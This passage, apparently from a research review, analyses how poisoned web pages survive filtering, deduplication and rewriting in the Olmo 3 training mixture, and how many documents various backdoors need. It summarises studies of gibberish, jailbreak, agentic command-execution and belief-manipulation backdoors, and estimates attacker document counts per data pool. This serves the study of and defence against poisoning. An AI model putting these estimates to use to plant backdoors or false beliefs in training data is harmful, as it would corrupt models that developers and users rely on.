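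Selecting documents by resemblance can also favour ones that a developer would rather avoid. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of English and French models, reports that some neural quality filters raise the share of leaked test questions in a training mixture. Nobody planted those questions to deceive a filter, so a classifier can increase the share of a small, unwanted group of documents by accident.

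### Which poisoned pages could score well

Plainly unnatural text gets low quality scores. *Winter Soldier* (2025) tested undisguised poison, and an NVIDIA quality classifier rated all of it as low quality. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that website owners use against AI crawlers, including some that generate endless pages of incoherent text. They tested two of these generators. At most 2% of the output survived their reproduction of the DCLM pipeline, and the learned classifier rejected most of the pages from one of the two. A page of gibberish would probably fall below Ai2's 40% cut, so the limit of seven repeats would not apply to it.

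Style alone can raise a document's quality score. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model reword 100,000 web pages in the style of an encyclopedia while keeping the information the same. They scored both versions with three classifiers that rate educational value from 0 to 5. The average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. In a further test of one classifier, it rose in all 26 subject areas. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of the pages went from a score of two or below to passing a threshold of three.

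The problem comes partly from the training labels, which a language model produced. Human raters scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than the language model did, although the researchers had picked pages where rewording changed the classifier's score most. All three classifiers read text with a small neural network and are more complex than fastText, so the effect may differ in size for Olmo 3. But fastText depends even more directly on word choice, so it would be surprising if style had no effect on it.

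When the poison is a short insertion in someone else's page, the classifier scores it together with the rest of the page. Graf and colleagues replaced real comments on web pages with poisoned ones of about 38 words and ran the pages through Ai2's classifier and filters. The replacement did not significantly change how many pages passed. One page that passed had a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page scored only 0.003, but that was nearly 300 times the threshold for its topic. Most ordinary web pages evidently score close to zero, so a page with a low score can pass if it ranks above enough of the others.

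In a separate test of three published poisoning attacks, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that poisoned documents and their clean originals survived filtering at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other. A poisoned passage in a high-scoring page is therefore likely to keep most of that page's repetition, which is up to seven passes in the top band. A little gibberish in such a page might also get through, though the tests of inserted comments used readable text.

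The same insensitivity also limits the attacker. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but the comments' survival rate did not significantly improve. If the surrounding page determines the score, a commenter cannot move a low-scoring page into the top band. Someone who writes the whole page has much more control over its rank.

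Nobody appears to have measured where poisoned pages fall among Ai2's 20 bands. Graf and colleagues used the right classifier but report only whether a page passed, and a page that passed could get almost no exposures or seven. Ai2 has released both the classifier and the pool, so other researchers could measure this without training a model.

The closest evidence comes from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers readable text and code with deliberate errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found at least one defect in 70% of the text documents. DCLM's classifier still scored 42.6% of the service's text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. If Poison Fountain pages ranked equally well in Olmo 3 and were evenly spread within the top 11%, they would get about 1.9 exposures each under the worked curve, more than three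 times the crawl average.

That figure is probably too high for Olmo 3. Most of the service's text reads like technical documentation, which may score well for its subject and style, but Ai2 would have ranked it mainly against other technical pages. The classifier's score also matters only for pages that pass the simpler rules on format and word use. In the full DCLM pipeline, those rules removed nearly all of the Poison Fountain text, and only 0.1% survived. They removed real technical documentation at a similar rate, so the poison failed because of its format rather than its errors.

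## Copies and rewrites that mixture tables do not count

A repetition factor understates how often a model trains on a document that has copies or rewrites elsewhere in the training data. It can also overstate exposure, because deduplication sometimes deletes a passage and keeps the rest of the document. Wikipedia's factor of 0.68 in Olmo 3 could therefore be far too low or too high for a particular sentence.

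### Copies on the web

Many websites republish Wikipedia's text, some to sell advertising next to it. Alshomary, Völske and colleagues (2018), in *Wikipedia Text Reuse*, searched a sample of Common Crawl for passages from Wikipedia, including reworded ones, and found 1.6 million cases. According to *TWikiL* (2022), a paper on Wikipedia links in tweets, those cases came from 4,898 websites. That is an average of about 330 per site, so much of the copying was probably done in bulk. The full crawl must contain more cases than the sample, but we cannot tell from the count how many copies a typical article has.

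Alshomary and colleagues found far more reuse inside Wikipedia, about 100 million cases. Editors who remove a false sentence from the article where it first appeared may overlook copies in other articles.

Common Crawl also visits the same addresses repeatedly. *CCAligned* (2019), a collection of translated web pages, combined 68 of its snapshots and kept one copy per address. This reduced 169.4 billion documents to 29.6 billion, so each address had been captured 5.7 times on average.

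Developers who combine several web collections can include the same page more than once, because most of these collections start from Common Crawl. The overlap varies widely. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) reports that two Arabic collections, C4 and CulturaX, share 9.16 billion tokens, while ArabicWeb24 and CulturaX share only 0.41 billion.

Two copies of the same web page may differ in their text. *FinGPT* (2023) compared two Finnish collections that different teams had extracted from Common Crawl. For pages in both collections, 73% of the five-word sequences in one version also appeared in the other, and 84% of those in the second version appeared in the first. A program that looks for exact copies would treat the two versions as different documents.

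In Dolma 1.7, a page included in Ai2's own crawl, C4 and RefinedWeb would appear about 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5 times on average, more often than a Wikipedia page, unless Ai2 removed copies between the three sources. The average factor of 0.67 for web text does not reflect this repetition.

### Copies of code and papers

GitHub users can copy a whole project to their own account, which is called forking, and programmers often paste files from one project into another. Each copy that remains in the pool adds exposures, so at a factor of 3, a poisoned file with five surviving copies would have 15 exposures. Ai2 took its code from Stack-Edu, a filtered selection from an existing GitHub collection, so the number of forks left in the pool depends partly on earlier choices by other developers.

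*Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus* (2014) compared articles by the seven-word sequences they shared and found that authors reused their own text about ten times as often as text from other people's papers that they cited. A false passage in a paper is therefore more likely to recur word for word in the author's later work, or in a thesis that includes the whole paper, than in other people's work.

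Papers seem to overlap less with web crawls than the crawls do with each other. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* found almost no shared text between a collection of PDFs and the other Arabic sources. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages and PDFs, 88% of documents had no likely near-copy in the German datasets used for comparison. The method can miss some near-copies, and because it looks for similar documents, it would not detect a short quotation from a paper.

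### How deduplication changes the count

Accidental copies can be very common when nobody removes them. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open reconstruction of LLaMA's training data, had an exact duplicate. One template for citing plant names appeared 213,900 times. More than 60% of the documents in the Pile were also duplicates, but its developers had repeated sources on purpose.

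For Olmo 3, Ai2 removed copies from its crawl in three steps, which *Olmo 3* describes:

1. **Exact matching.** Ai2 computed a short code from the text of each page and kept one page per code. This reduced 38.7 billion pages to 12.8 billion.
2. **Near-duplicate matching.** A method called MinHash grouped pages that were almost the same, such as an article on several sites with different headers. Ai2 kept the most recently crawled page in each group, which left 9.8 billion.
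3. **Repeated passages.** Ai2 searched for passages of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words, that occurred more than once. It deleted the repeats but kept at least one occurrence. This removed 14% of the remaining text and left 9.7 billion pages.

Before these steps, the crawl contained about four pages for every one that survived. Accidental repetition was therefore of the same order as the repetition Ai2 later added deliberately, and the two would have multiplied. If ten copies of a page had stayed in the top quality band, seven passes would have produced 70 exposures instead of seven. Deduplication happens before the deliberate repetition, so it does not reduce the seven exposures that each remaining page in that band receives.

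This also limits the formula E = n × s × R. If an attacker publishes the same page on 100 sites, n is 100, but deduplication may leave only one copy. The chance of survival, s, then falls as copies are added, so exposures depend on the number of distinct texts.

However, the near-duplicate step can miss copies because Ai2 split the crawl into 32 parts and searched each one separately. If it assigned pages at random, two near-copies would end up in different parts 31 times out of 32, and both would remain. This step would then leave at most 32 copies of a heavily mirrored article, one in each part. Ai2 still removed 23% of pages, so either many pages had dozens of near-copies or the split kept similar pages together.

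Deduplication also treats an altered article and its correct version as near-copies. The rule is to keep the latest page, whether or not it is correct. This may discard the false version, or keep it if the latest capture comes from a mirror that has not picked up a correction.

The third step can delete a false sentence even when that sentence occurs only once. After marking the repeated passages, Ai2 also removed short pieces of text between them. If an altered article and its correct version both reach this step, the text on either side of the false sentence is repeated. If Ai2's program deletes that text from the altered article, it also deletes the false sentence. Part of the page may stay in the pool and count towards its repetition factor, even though the false sentence is gone.

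Graf and colleagues included a filter for duplicate documents in their simulation of poisoned comments, but it did not affect how many comments survived. Such a filter compares whole pages, so it finds little to match when a page is unique except for the comment.

### The same document in two pools

Some developers also remove copies between sources. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes a multilingual training set whose developers inspected its sources by hand and found overlap between three collections of scientific papers. They also removed the Wikipedia and GitHub pages from their web crawl because they already had both from other sources.

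The main text of *Olmo 3* describes deduplication within the crawl and within the academic PDFs, but doesn't mention comparing documents across pools. An arXiv paper could therefore appear in both the arXiv pool, with a factor of 2.4, and the PDF pool, with a factor of 0.83, for a total of about 3.2 exposures. Even if the pools were compared, a simple text comparison might miss the match, because the arXiv pool keeps the LaTeX source while the PDF pool contains text extracted from the finished pages.

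FineMath is a more important case because all of its pages come from Common Crawl, and the main crawl pool covers the same period. Unless Ai2 removed the overlap, a mathematical page could appear 4.5 times in training through FineMath and up to seven more times through the crawl. Ai2 limited repetition separately for each source and quality band, so the total of 11.5 would not break either limit. The maximum advantage over an average crawl page would rise from thirteenfold to about twenty-one-fold.

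### Rewrites

Developers increasingly use language models to rewrite good documents, because training repeatedly on the same text brings diminishing returns. *Kimi K2* (2025), which describes a model from Moonshot AI, compares rewriting with repetition. The team continued training an early version of the model on Wikipedia-style text in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

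| Training text | Passes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rephrased version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rephrased versions | 1 each | 28.94% |

The best result, from training on ten different versions, is 5.2 percentage points above plain repetition. A single rephrasing, also trained on for ten passes, gained 3.6 points, so the extra versions added only 1.6. Perhaps the rephrased text was easier to learn from. We cannot calculate how many ordinary repeats a rewrite equals without the model's score before this training. Still, the results suggest that a count of exposures should include rewrites, at least for facts.

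Moonshot AI rephrased each of its large collections at most twice and checked that each new version agreed with its source. That check can find errors that the rewriting model introduces, but a faithful rewrite of a false sentence would pass. The company also translated mathematical texts into English, so poisoned pages in other languages could enter English training data.

Ai2 kept such material out of Olmo 3's main pretraining mixture and used it in mid-training. About 31 billion of the 100 billion tokens in that stage came from six sets of text that models had generated from web pages, Reddit posts, Wikipedia or code. One set contains rewritten versions of FineMath's highest-scoring pages, and Ai2 used all of it. One of those pages could therefore have another exposure, in rewritten form, in addition to the 11.5.

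Wikipedia gains even more in proportion. Ai2 had a model write reading-comprehension questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, and used 3.0 billion tokens of them in mid-training. They made up 3% of that stage, whereas Wikipedia itself made up 0.04% of the main mix. The main run drew only 2.51 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. If a generated token counts the same as an original one, including both raises the factor from 0.68 to about 1.5.

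Whether poison survives the rewriting depends on its type. Graf and colleagues inserted four types, each into at least 250 web pages that had passed all their filters. They split the pages into paragraphs, had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, and checked whether the poison was still there.

| Type of poison | What had to survive | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief manipulation | The claim | 65.3% |
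| Jailbreak backdoor | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Jailbreak backdoor | The unsafe answer | 70.0% |
| Gibberish backdoor | The trigger and the random characters | 1.2% |
| Prompt-repeating backdoor | The exact repetition | 1.0% |

Paraphrasing kept about two thirds of the false or biased claims but almost eliminated the gibberish. In the jailbreak backdoor, which is meant to make a model answer harmful requests after a trigger, paraphrasing removed the trigger far more often than the unsafe answers. A model could still learn from those answers but would be unlikely to connect them with the trigger.

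These rates apply only to the rewritten pages. If a developer also trains on the originals, a gibberish attack keeps all its original exposures but gains almost no new ones. If the rewrites replace the originals, they remove almost all the gibberish and about a third of the claims. The experiment tested only paraphrases of prose. Poisoned content would probably survive other kinds of rewriting at different rates, because a model that writes questions about a passage must choose which facts to ask about, and one that improves code might repair a deliberate fault.

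### One false sentence in an encyclopedia article

Suppose an English Wikipedia article contained a false sentence in March 2023, when the copy that Ai2 used for Olmo 3 was made. The table shows how that sentence would enter the training run.

| Route | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The article in the Wikipedia pool | Average factor of 0.68 | Whether the run used this article, since at least 36% were left out |
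| The same passage in another Wikipedia article | Average factor of 0.68 | Whether an editor had copied it |
| Wikipedia's own page or a mirror in the crawl | Factor from 0 to 7, with an average of 0.55 | How many copies survived, which version Ai2 kept and how it scored |
| Quotations on other web pages | The same range of factors | How many there were |
| Academic PDFs | Average factor of 0.83 | How many repeated the sentence |
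| Questions written from Wikipedia | Ai2 used 71% of the generated text | Whether any question or answer contained the claim |
| Web pages in mid-training | Ai2 used about 1.7% of the pool, which held only top-scoring pages | Whether a copy scored highly enough |

The expected number of exposures for the sentence is the sum over these routes:

E = R₀ + (c₁ × R₁ + c₂ × R₂ + …) + m × q × Rₘ

R₀ is the Wikipedia pool's factor. Each c is the number of copies in another pool, and the R beside it is that pool's factor. The last term covers rewrites of the passage, where m is the number of rewrites, q is the chance that each one keeps the claim, and Rₘ is how often the run uses each one.

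For a rough estimate, assume that one copy survives in the crawl and has the average factor of 0.55. The generated questions come in 22.3 million documents, about 3.3 for every document in the Wikipedia pool. If those 3.3 divide an article between them, one covers the false sentence, so m is 1. Using the 65% survival rate from the paraphrasing test for q gives

0.68 + 0.55 + (1 × 0.65 × 0.71) = 1.7

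That is two and a half times the factor in the mixture table. The total rises to 8.1 if the crawl copy is in the top quality band, and stays at 0.68 if the sentence has no copies or rewrites. The values of c, m and q are guesses, and the crawl copy affects the total most.

Researchers could replace some of these guesses with counts. Ai2 has released the text it used in both stages, so anyone with enough computing power could search it for a false sentence known to have been in Wikipedia in March 2023. Exact copies would be easy to find, but for rewrites someone would have to check whether each related question or paraphrase still makes the false claim.

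## What extra exposures do to the model

A high-scoring mathematical page that sits in two pools may appear more than eleven times in a training run, while many Wikipedia articles never appear. The difference matters to an attacker only if extra exposures make the model more likely to learn the poison. Researchers have directly tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data, but they have much less evidence on whether a second exposure to the same document has as much effect as a first exposure to a new one.

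### Number or share

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that earlier research found to give the best model for a fixed amount of computing. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. The runs ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained each combination three times with different random seeds.

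The poisoned documents were meant to install the gibberish backdoor, which was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase of more than 50 meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, the backdoor did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.007% of the tokens in the shortest runs and 0.00016% in the longest, so a 43-fold change in the poisoning rate had no clear effect on the result.

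These runs do not quite prove that clean text fails to dilute the poison, because model size and training data grew together. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may have cancelled out any dilution. For a given model size, the amount of clean text varied only fourfold.

Two smaller sets of experiments separate size from dilution better. In one, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. When they raised the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate rose only from about 30 to about 34, according to a curve they fitted to the results. They warn that other formulas would fit similarly well, so the exact numbers mean little, but a hundredfold dilution clearly had a small effect.

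The other set of runs continued the pretraining of a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters from the open Pythia family, with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. This time the poison was meant to create the backdoor that switches the model's language from English to German. Runs with the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, even though some had far more clean text between those examples.

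Souly and colleagues trained models on batches of 1,024 examples, updating the parameters once per batch. The model learned the backdoor from fewer poisoned examples when they made up a tenth of each poisoned batch than when they made up half. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison. Spreading 500 poisoned examples across five batches, rather than putting them all in one, lets them contribute to five updates.

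If that explanation is right, upsampling produces the more effective kind of repetition for poisoning, because a page upsampled by a factor of seven normally appears in seven different batches, each a separate update. The researchers also expect the density effect to disappear in realistic attacks, where few batches would contain more than one poisoned document.

The earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so a higher poisoning rate also meant more poisoned text. For the gibberish attack, they lowered the rate in tenfold steps from 0.1% to 0.0001%. The attack clearly persisted through post-training at 0.001%, or a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%.

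That result is consistent with a threshold of a few hundred documents. The 250 documents that worked for Souly and colleagues contain about 420,000 tokens. That would be 0.0004% of a 100-billion-token run, which is between Zhang and colleagues' two lowest rates. The match is loose because Zhang and colleagues used shorter documents, so their million tokens contained more documents, and because they tested the models after post-training.

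The gibberish attack was about as strong when 0.01% of the pretraining data was poisoned as when 0.1% was. Once there is enough poison for the model to learn the behaviour, a tenfold increase adds little. Extra exposures therefore help an attacker most when there are too few poisoned documents to teach the behaviour.

### The same comparison for altered preferences

The training runs of Graf and colleagues allow a similar comparison for belief manipulation. The team trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter and poisoned 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. The poison favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The team measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models did so 52% to 55% of the time.

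The larger models were trained on more data, so some pairs of runs contain nearly the same number of poisoned tokens even though their poisoning rates differ by a factor of ten. The table compares these pairs. The shift is the percentage-point increase over a clean model of the same size, measured before instruction tuning.

| Poisoned tokens in each run | Smaller model | Shift | Larger model | Shift |
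|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million parameters, 0.01% poisoned | 9.5 | 709 million, 0.001% | 11.1 |
| About 560,000 | 150 million, 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | 11.2 |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million, 0.1% | 18.6 | 709 million, 0.01% | 17.6 |
| About 5.6 million | 150 million, 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | 18.7 |

In three of the four pairs, the shifts are within two points of each other. In the second pair, the model with the higher poisoning rate shifted by almost five points more. By contrast, when the rate stays at 0.001%, the shift grows from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which had twenty times as much poison. The amount of poison therefore predicts the shift better than the poisoning rate does. The models in each pair also differ in size, so dilution and the larger model's greater capacity to learn may again have offset each other.

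### More difficult behaviours

A threshold of 250 documents does not apply to every attack. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them to follow instructions and use a command line. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

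When the trigger was text that could occur in an ordinary request and 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned (about 500,000 documents), the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model and 13.1% in the smallest. Both models had the same number and share of poisoned documents, so model size alone made the difference. Size mattered less in the gibberish experiments, where the same 250 documents worked about equally well in small and large models.

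The backdoor was much weaker when the trigger was a rare string of characters. The attack worked on 20.0% of prompts in one run with 500,000 poisoned documents, 0.8% with 50,000, and 1.4% with 2,500. The two low figures are too noisy to rank, and Hu and colleagues trained only one model at each of the lower doses. Even so, this backdoor barely worked with ten times the number of documents that reliably produced gibberish.

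For a narrow behaviour such as producing gibberish after a trigger, the number of poisoned documents is a better measure than their share of the training data, at least up to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens. How many documents an attacker needs depends on how hard the behaviour is to learn and how large the model is. Repeating a source helps an attacker who has a fixed number of documents in it, because the clean text added by a longer run or a larger mixture does not cancel the extra exposures.

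### Damage to ordinary performance

The share of poisoned text matters more for general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with clean ones of the same size and training length and measured their perplexity on clean text. No trigger was involved. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

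Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoning rate and C is a constant. The exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

If a clean model is at the lowest point of its loss, a little poison moves its parameters by a distance proportional to ε. Near the bottom of a smooth curve, the loss rises with the square of that distance, so the damage should grow as ε². Halder and colleagues prove this for a broad class of smooth models, which means a fractional exponent must have another cause.

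They find a possible cause in data where a few extreme examples carry much of the information. In their mathematical model, a simplified form of regression, the learner cuts off extreme values at a level τ. A higher cut-off keeps more of the information in rare clean examples but also lets the poison pull harder on the estimate. Suppose the error from discarding clean information falls as τ^(−β), while the error from poison grows as ε × τ^γ. The two are equal when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)). At that cut-off the error is proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)), and since the loss depends on the squared error, the exponent is

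a = 2β / (β + γ)

In the full model, the exponent a also depends on the amount of data per parameter. Let q describe how quickly extreme examples become rare, so that a higher q means fewer of them. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples, a = q / (q + 2). With q = 3, a is 0.6, and halving the poisoning rate would remove about a third of the damage. If examples far outnumber parameters, a = 2 − 2/q. With the same q, a is 1.33, and halving the rate would remove about 60% of the damage.

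This theory is compatible with the finding on document counts because it describes damage to general performance rather than the success of a backdoor. Halder and colleagues also used higher poisoning rates than the backdoor studies. Seven passes through 250 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used would total about 3 million tokens, or 0.00005% of the Olmo 3 run. General damage is a concern when someone controls a large share of the training text, but an attacker with a few hundred pages would seek a narrower effect.

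### What the count of 250 leaves open

Souly and colleagues almost certainly used 250 different documents once each. They built every document from a passage of ordinary text, the trigger and a newly generated run of random tokens, so two documents would hardly ever be the same. They do not explicitly say that each one appeared only once in pretraining, but their figures imply it. The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, and 250 of them make up the 0.00016% of training tokens reported for the largest model, a percentage that would have been higher with repeats.

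Their experiments therefore use 250 distinct documents with one exposure each, and do not test whether 36 documents with seven exposures each, about 250 exposures in all, would work as well.

Repeating a poisoned document could have a weaker or stronger effect than adding distinct ones. Across many distinct documents, the surrounding text and the gibberish vary, and only the trigger and the kind of text that follows it stay the same, so the model has to learn the general connection between them. When a document repeats, the model can also improve its predictions by memorising that document's exact text, which need not make it write gibberish after the trigger elsewhere. But each repeat is another update that links the trigger with gibberish, and the number of such updates matters if the explanation of the batch results is right.

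Thirty-six documents are still fairly varied, so memorisation may not be a serious obstacle when the model trains on each one seven times. It would matter more if an attacker had only two or three documents and relied on a source that was repeated very many times.

### Evidence from repeated text

Graf and colleagues' experiments show that repeats can have an effect, although they were not designed to test this. The experiments used only 40 short texts for each combination of companies, format and poisoning rate. In the smallest model, a rate of 0.001% is 26,000 poisoned tokens. At about 50 tokens per text, the 40 texts contain 2,000 tokens, so the run must have used each text about 13 times.

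| Poisoning rate | Estimated exposures per text | Shift in the 65-million-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 13 | 3.0 points |
| 0.01% | 130 | 9.5 points |
| 0.1% | 1,300 | 18.6 points |

The shift grew sixfold across the three rates even though the number of distinct texts stayed the same, so exposures after the first also had an effect. The effect extended beyond memory of the 40 texts, since the researchers measured it on 20 other statements about the same companies.

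Each tenfold increase in exposures added between 6 and 9 points, so the average effect of one exposure fell steeply. Thousands of distinct texts might have levelled off in the same way, because a model that already prefers one company has less room to shift. The decline therefore doesn't necessarily mean that repeats became less effective than new texts. In the largest model, the shift barely changed between an estimated 2,600 and 26,000 exposures per text. An attacker's pages in a real mixture would have between one and about a dozen exposures, which is near the bottom of the smallest model's range and far below the largest model's range.

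Zhang and colleagues probably also used heavy repetition to plant false beliefs. They used 40 training questions for each of 100 comparisons, so 100 million poisoned tokens comes to an average of 25,000 per question. Unless they wrote hundreds of different answers to each question, the models were trained on the same answers many times.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, measured the effect of repeats on memory more directly. They ran ten experiments in a single training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. In one, they added test questions with the correct answers to the training data. The model's score rose by about 1 percentage point on questions that appeared four times and by 19 points on questions that appeared 144 times, or 36 times as often.

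Another experiment added unusual strings, called canaries, to the training data to measure how easily an outsider could tell that a text had been included. The measured risk was twice as high after sixteen exposures as after one. The effect clearly grew with more exposures in both experiments, but at very different rates, partly because one measured a test score and the other a privacy risk. Neither measure can be converted into a number of poisoned documents.

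Repeating a text in the training data can increase exact copying more than proportionally. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks*, found that models reproduced a text that occurred ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that occurred once. An attack that depends on a model reproducing one fixed string, such as a web address, might benefit similarly from repetition. The finding may apply less to attacks that teach a general preference or a habit of writing gibberish, because these are less like copying.

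A model can also learn an exact text without seeing exact repeats of it. In a further experiment, the model that Bordt and Pawelczyk trained could complete 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, although none had appeared in that exact form in the training data. Slightly different versions of a document may therefore reinforce one another, and the line between a repeat and a distinct document is less sharp than a document count implies.

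None of these poisoning studies directly tested the difference between repeated and distinct documents by keeping the number of exposures fixed and varying how many distinct poisoned documents provided them. The closest comparison is Moonshot AI's test of rephrasing on clean text, in which a model learned slightly more from varied versions of a text than from repeats of a single version.

### When more passes do nothing

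Repetition had no effect on at least one backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another copy of the model, which had been told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German words. Every request for a list mentioned the name Michael, which served as the trigger. This kind of training can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it.

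The model never answered in German after ten passes through the lists, or even after training on the same lists for 21 times as many steps. With twenty times as many distinct lists, it answered in German at most 4% of the time. But after training on the original 5,000 lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones from requests with other names or no name, it gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and still answered in English when the name was missing.

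In this case, adding clean examples to the poisoned ones made the poison more effective. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model needs clean examples for contrast. When every example has both the trigger and the number task, either one could be what predicts German. In the clean lists, the task occurs without German, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation. The added examples had to resemble the poisoned ones, because unrelated instructions did not produce the effect on their own.

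The researchers found the same pattern without a German-speaking teacher. They trained models on 600 answers that gave old-fashioned names for birds, again with Michael as the trigger, and tested whether the models then wrote like someone from the nineteenth century. At most 10% of the answers to prompts with the trigger were in that style. After the researchers added 20,000 answers with modern bird names, the share was 72% for Qwen3-8B and 77% for a second model.

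These experiments concern fine-tuning, where a developer may train on a small set of very similar examples. A pretraining run has billions of clean documents, so it is less likely to lack clean examples that contrast with the poisoned ones. Still, the results show that the number of exposures is not always what limits an attack. Training a model only on a suspicious set of documents is also a risky way to test them, because the model may learn nothing from them until they are mixed with clean text.

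Too much clean text can also weaken the poisoning. With the fine-tuning set held at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when none or all of them were. A minimum number of poisoned examples was necessary even with many clean ones, so an attacker with too few poisoned documents could not make up for the shortage by adding clean text instead of repeating them.

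### Converting 250 documents

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) estimated the value of repeats for ordinary text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained models on the same text for different numbers of passes and fitted a law that converts repeated tokens into an equivalent amount of new ones. For a single document with a repetition factor R of at least one, the law gives an effective dose of

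V = 1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R*))

The first pass over a document counts as one new document, and each later pass counts for slightly less than the one before. The fitted constant R*, about 15.4, controls how quickly the value declines. Four passes are worth 3.7 new documents, seven are worth 6.0, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4.

The researchers fitted this constant to the loss on ordinary text, so it measures how much repeated text helps a model predict other text. Nobody fitted it to the success of a backdoor, but the following table uses it as a middle case. The table shows how many distinct documents would need to survive curation to match the effect of 250 documents with one exposure each.

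| Repetition factor | Example in Olmo 3 | Repeats have full effect | Repeats lose value as ordinary text does | Repeats have no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Code | 83 | 87 | 250 |
| 4.5 | FineMath | 56 | 61 | 250 |
| 7 | Top quality band of the crawl | 36 | 42 | 250 |
| 11.5 | Page in both FineMath and the top band, if the overlap remained | 22 | 29 | 250 |

At a factor of seven, an attacker would need 36 documents if each repeat had as much effect as a new document, 42 if repeats followed the law for ordinary text, and 250 if repeats had no effect. In the Wikipedia pool, where the factor is 0.68, the attacker would need about 370 in all three cases, because most pages appear once or not at all.

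The exact value of the constant hardly matters here compared with whether repeats teach a backdoor at all. At a factor of seven, an attacker would need only six more documents if repeats followed the law for ordinary text than if they had full effect, but over 200 more if they had no effect. If each repeat had a tenth of the effect of a new document, seven exposures would have the effect of 1.6 new documents, and an attacker would need 156. At half the effect, the attacker would need 63.

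The case in which repeats have no effect looks too pessimistic for an attacker, at least for belief manipulation, because the shifts Graf and colleagues measured grew with repeated use of the same 40 texts. There is no equivalent evidence for gibberish backdoors. The law may also underestimate the effect of repeats where memory of the exact text helps. It gives 144 passes only about 4.4 times the effect of four, but in Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment with test questions they had 19 times the effect.

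The starting figure of 250 is uncertain too. Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 documents, which failed, and 250, which worked. If 120 would have been enough, an attacker would need only about 17 documents if the model saw each one seven times and each repeat had as much effect as a new document.

Applying the 250-document figure to a current model also goes well beyond the experiment's conditions. Souly and colleagues used at most about 40 training tokens per parameter, while the smaller Olmo 3 model had about 850. Its training run was 23 times as long as their longest, and 250 documents of the same length would make up only 0.000007% of its tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed may stay nearly constant at that dilution, but these experiments cannot confirm it.

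### Training after the last exposure

Training on clean text after the poison can partly undo its effect. When Souly and colleagues trained their Pythia models for at least 1,700 more steps without poison, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had distributed the poison earlier, though they had too few cases to explain the pattern. In the fine-tuning experiments with Llama, a backdoor learned at the start almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

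Repeating a poisoned document can shorten the stretch of clean text after its last appearance. If the document appears once, at a random point, half the training run follows it on average. If it appears seven times at random points, an average of one eighth of the run follows the last appearance. This could matter for a false claim that rests on one or two documents, but it would make little difference to an attacker with 250, since some of those would appear near the end of the run anyway.

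Bordt and Pawelczyk found signs that data seen late in training leaves a stronger trace. They added faint random signals to some of the training data and could detect the later ones more reliably in the finished model. But developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which makes each change to the model smaller. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate in fine-tuning experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% attack success rate rose from 20 to 90. A late exposure therefore has less time to fade but may have a smaller initial effect.

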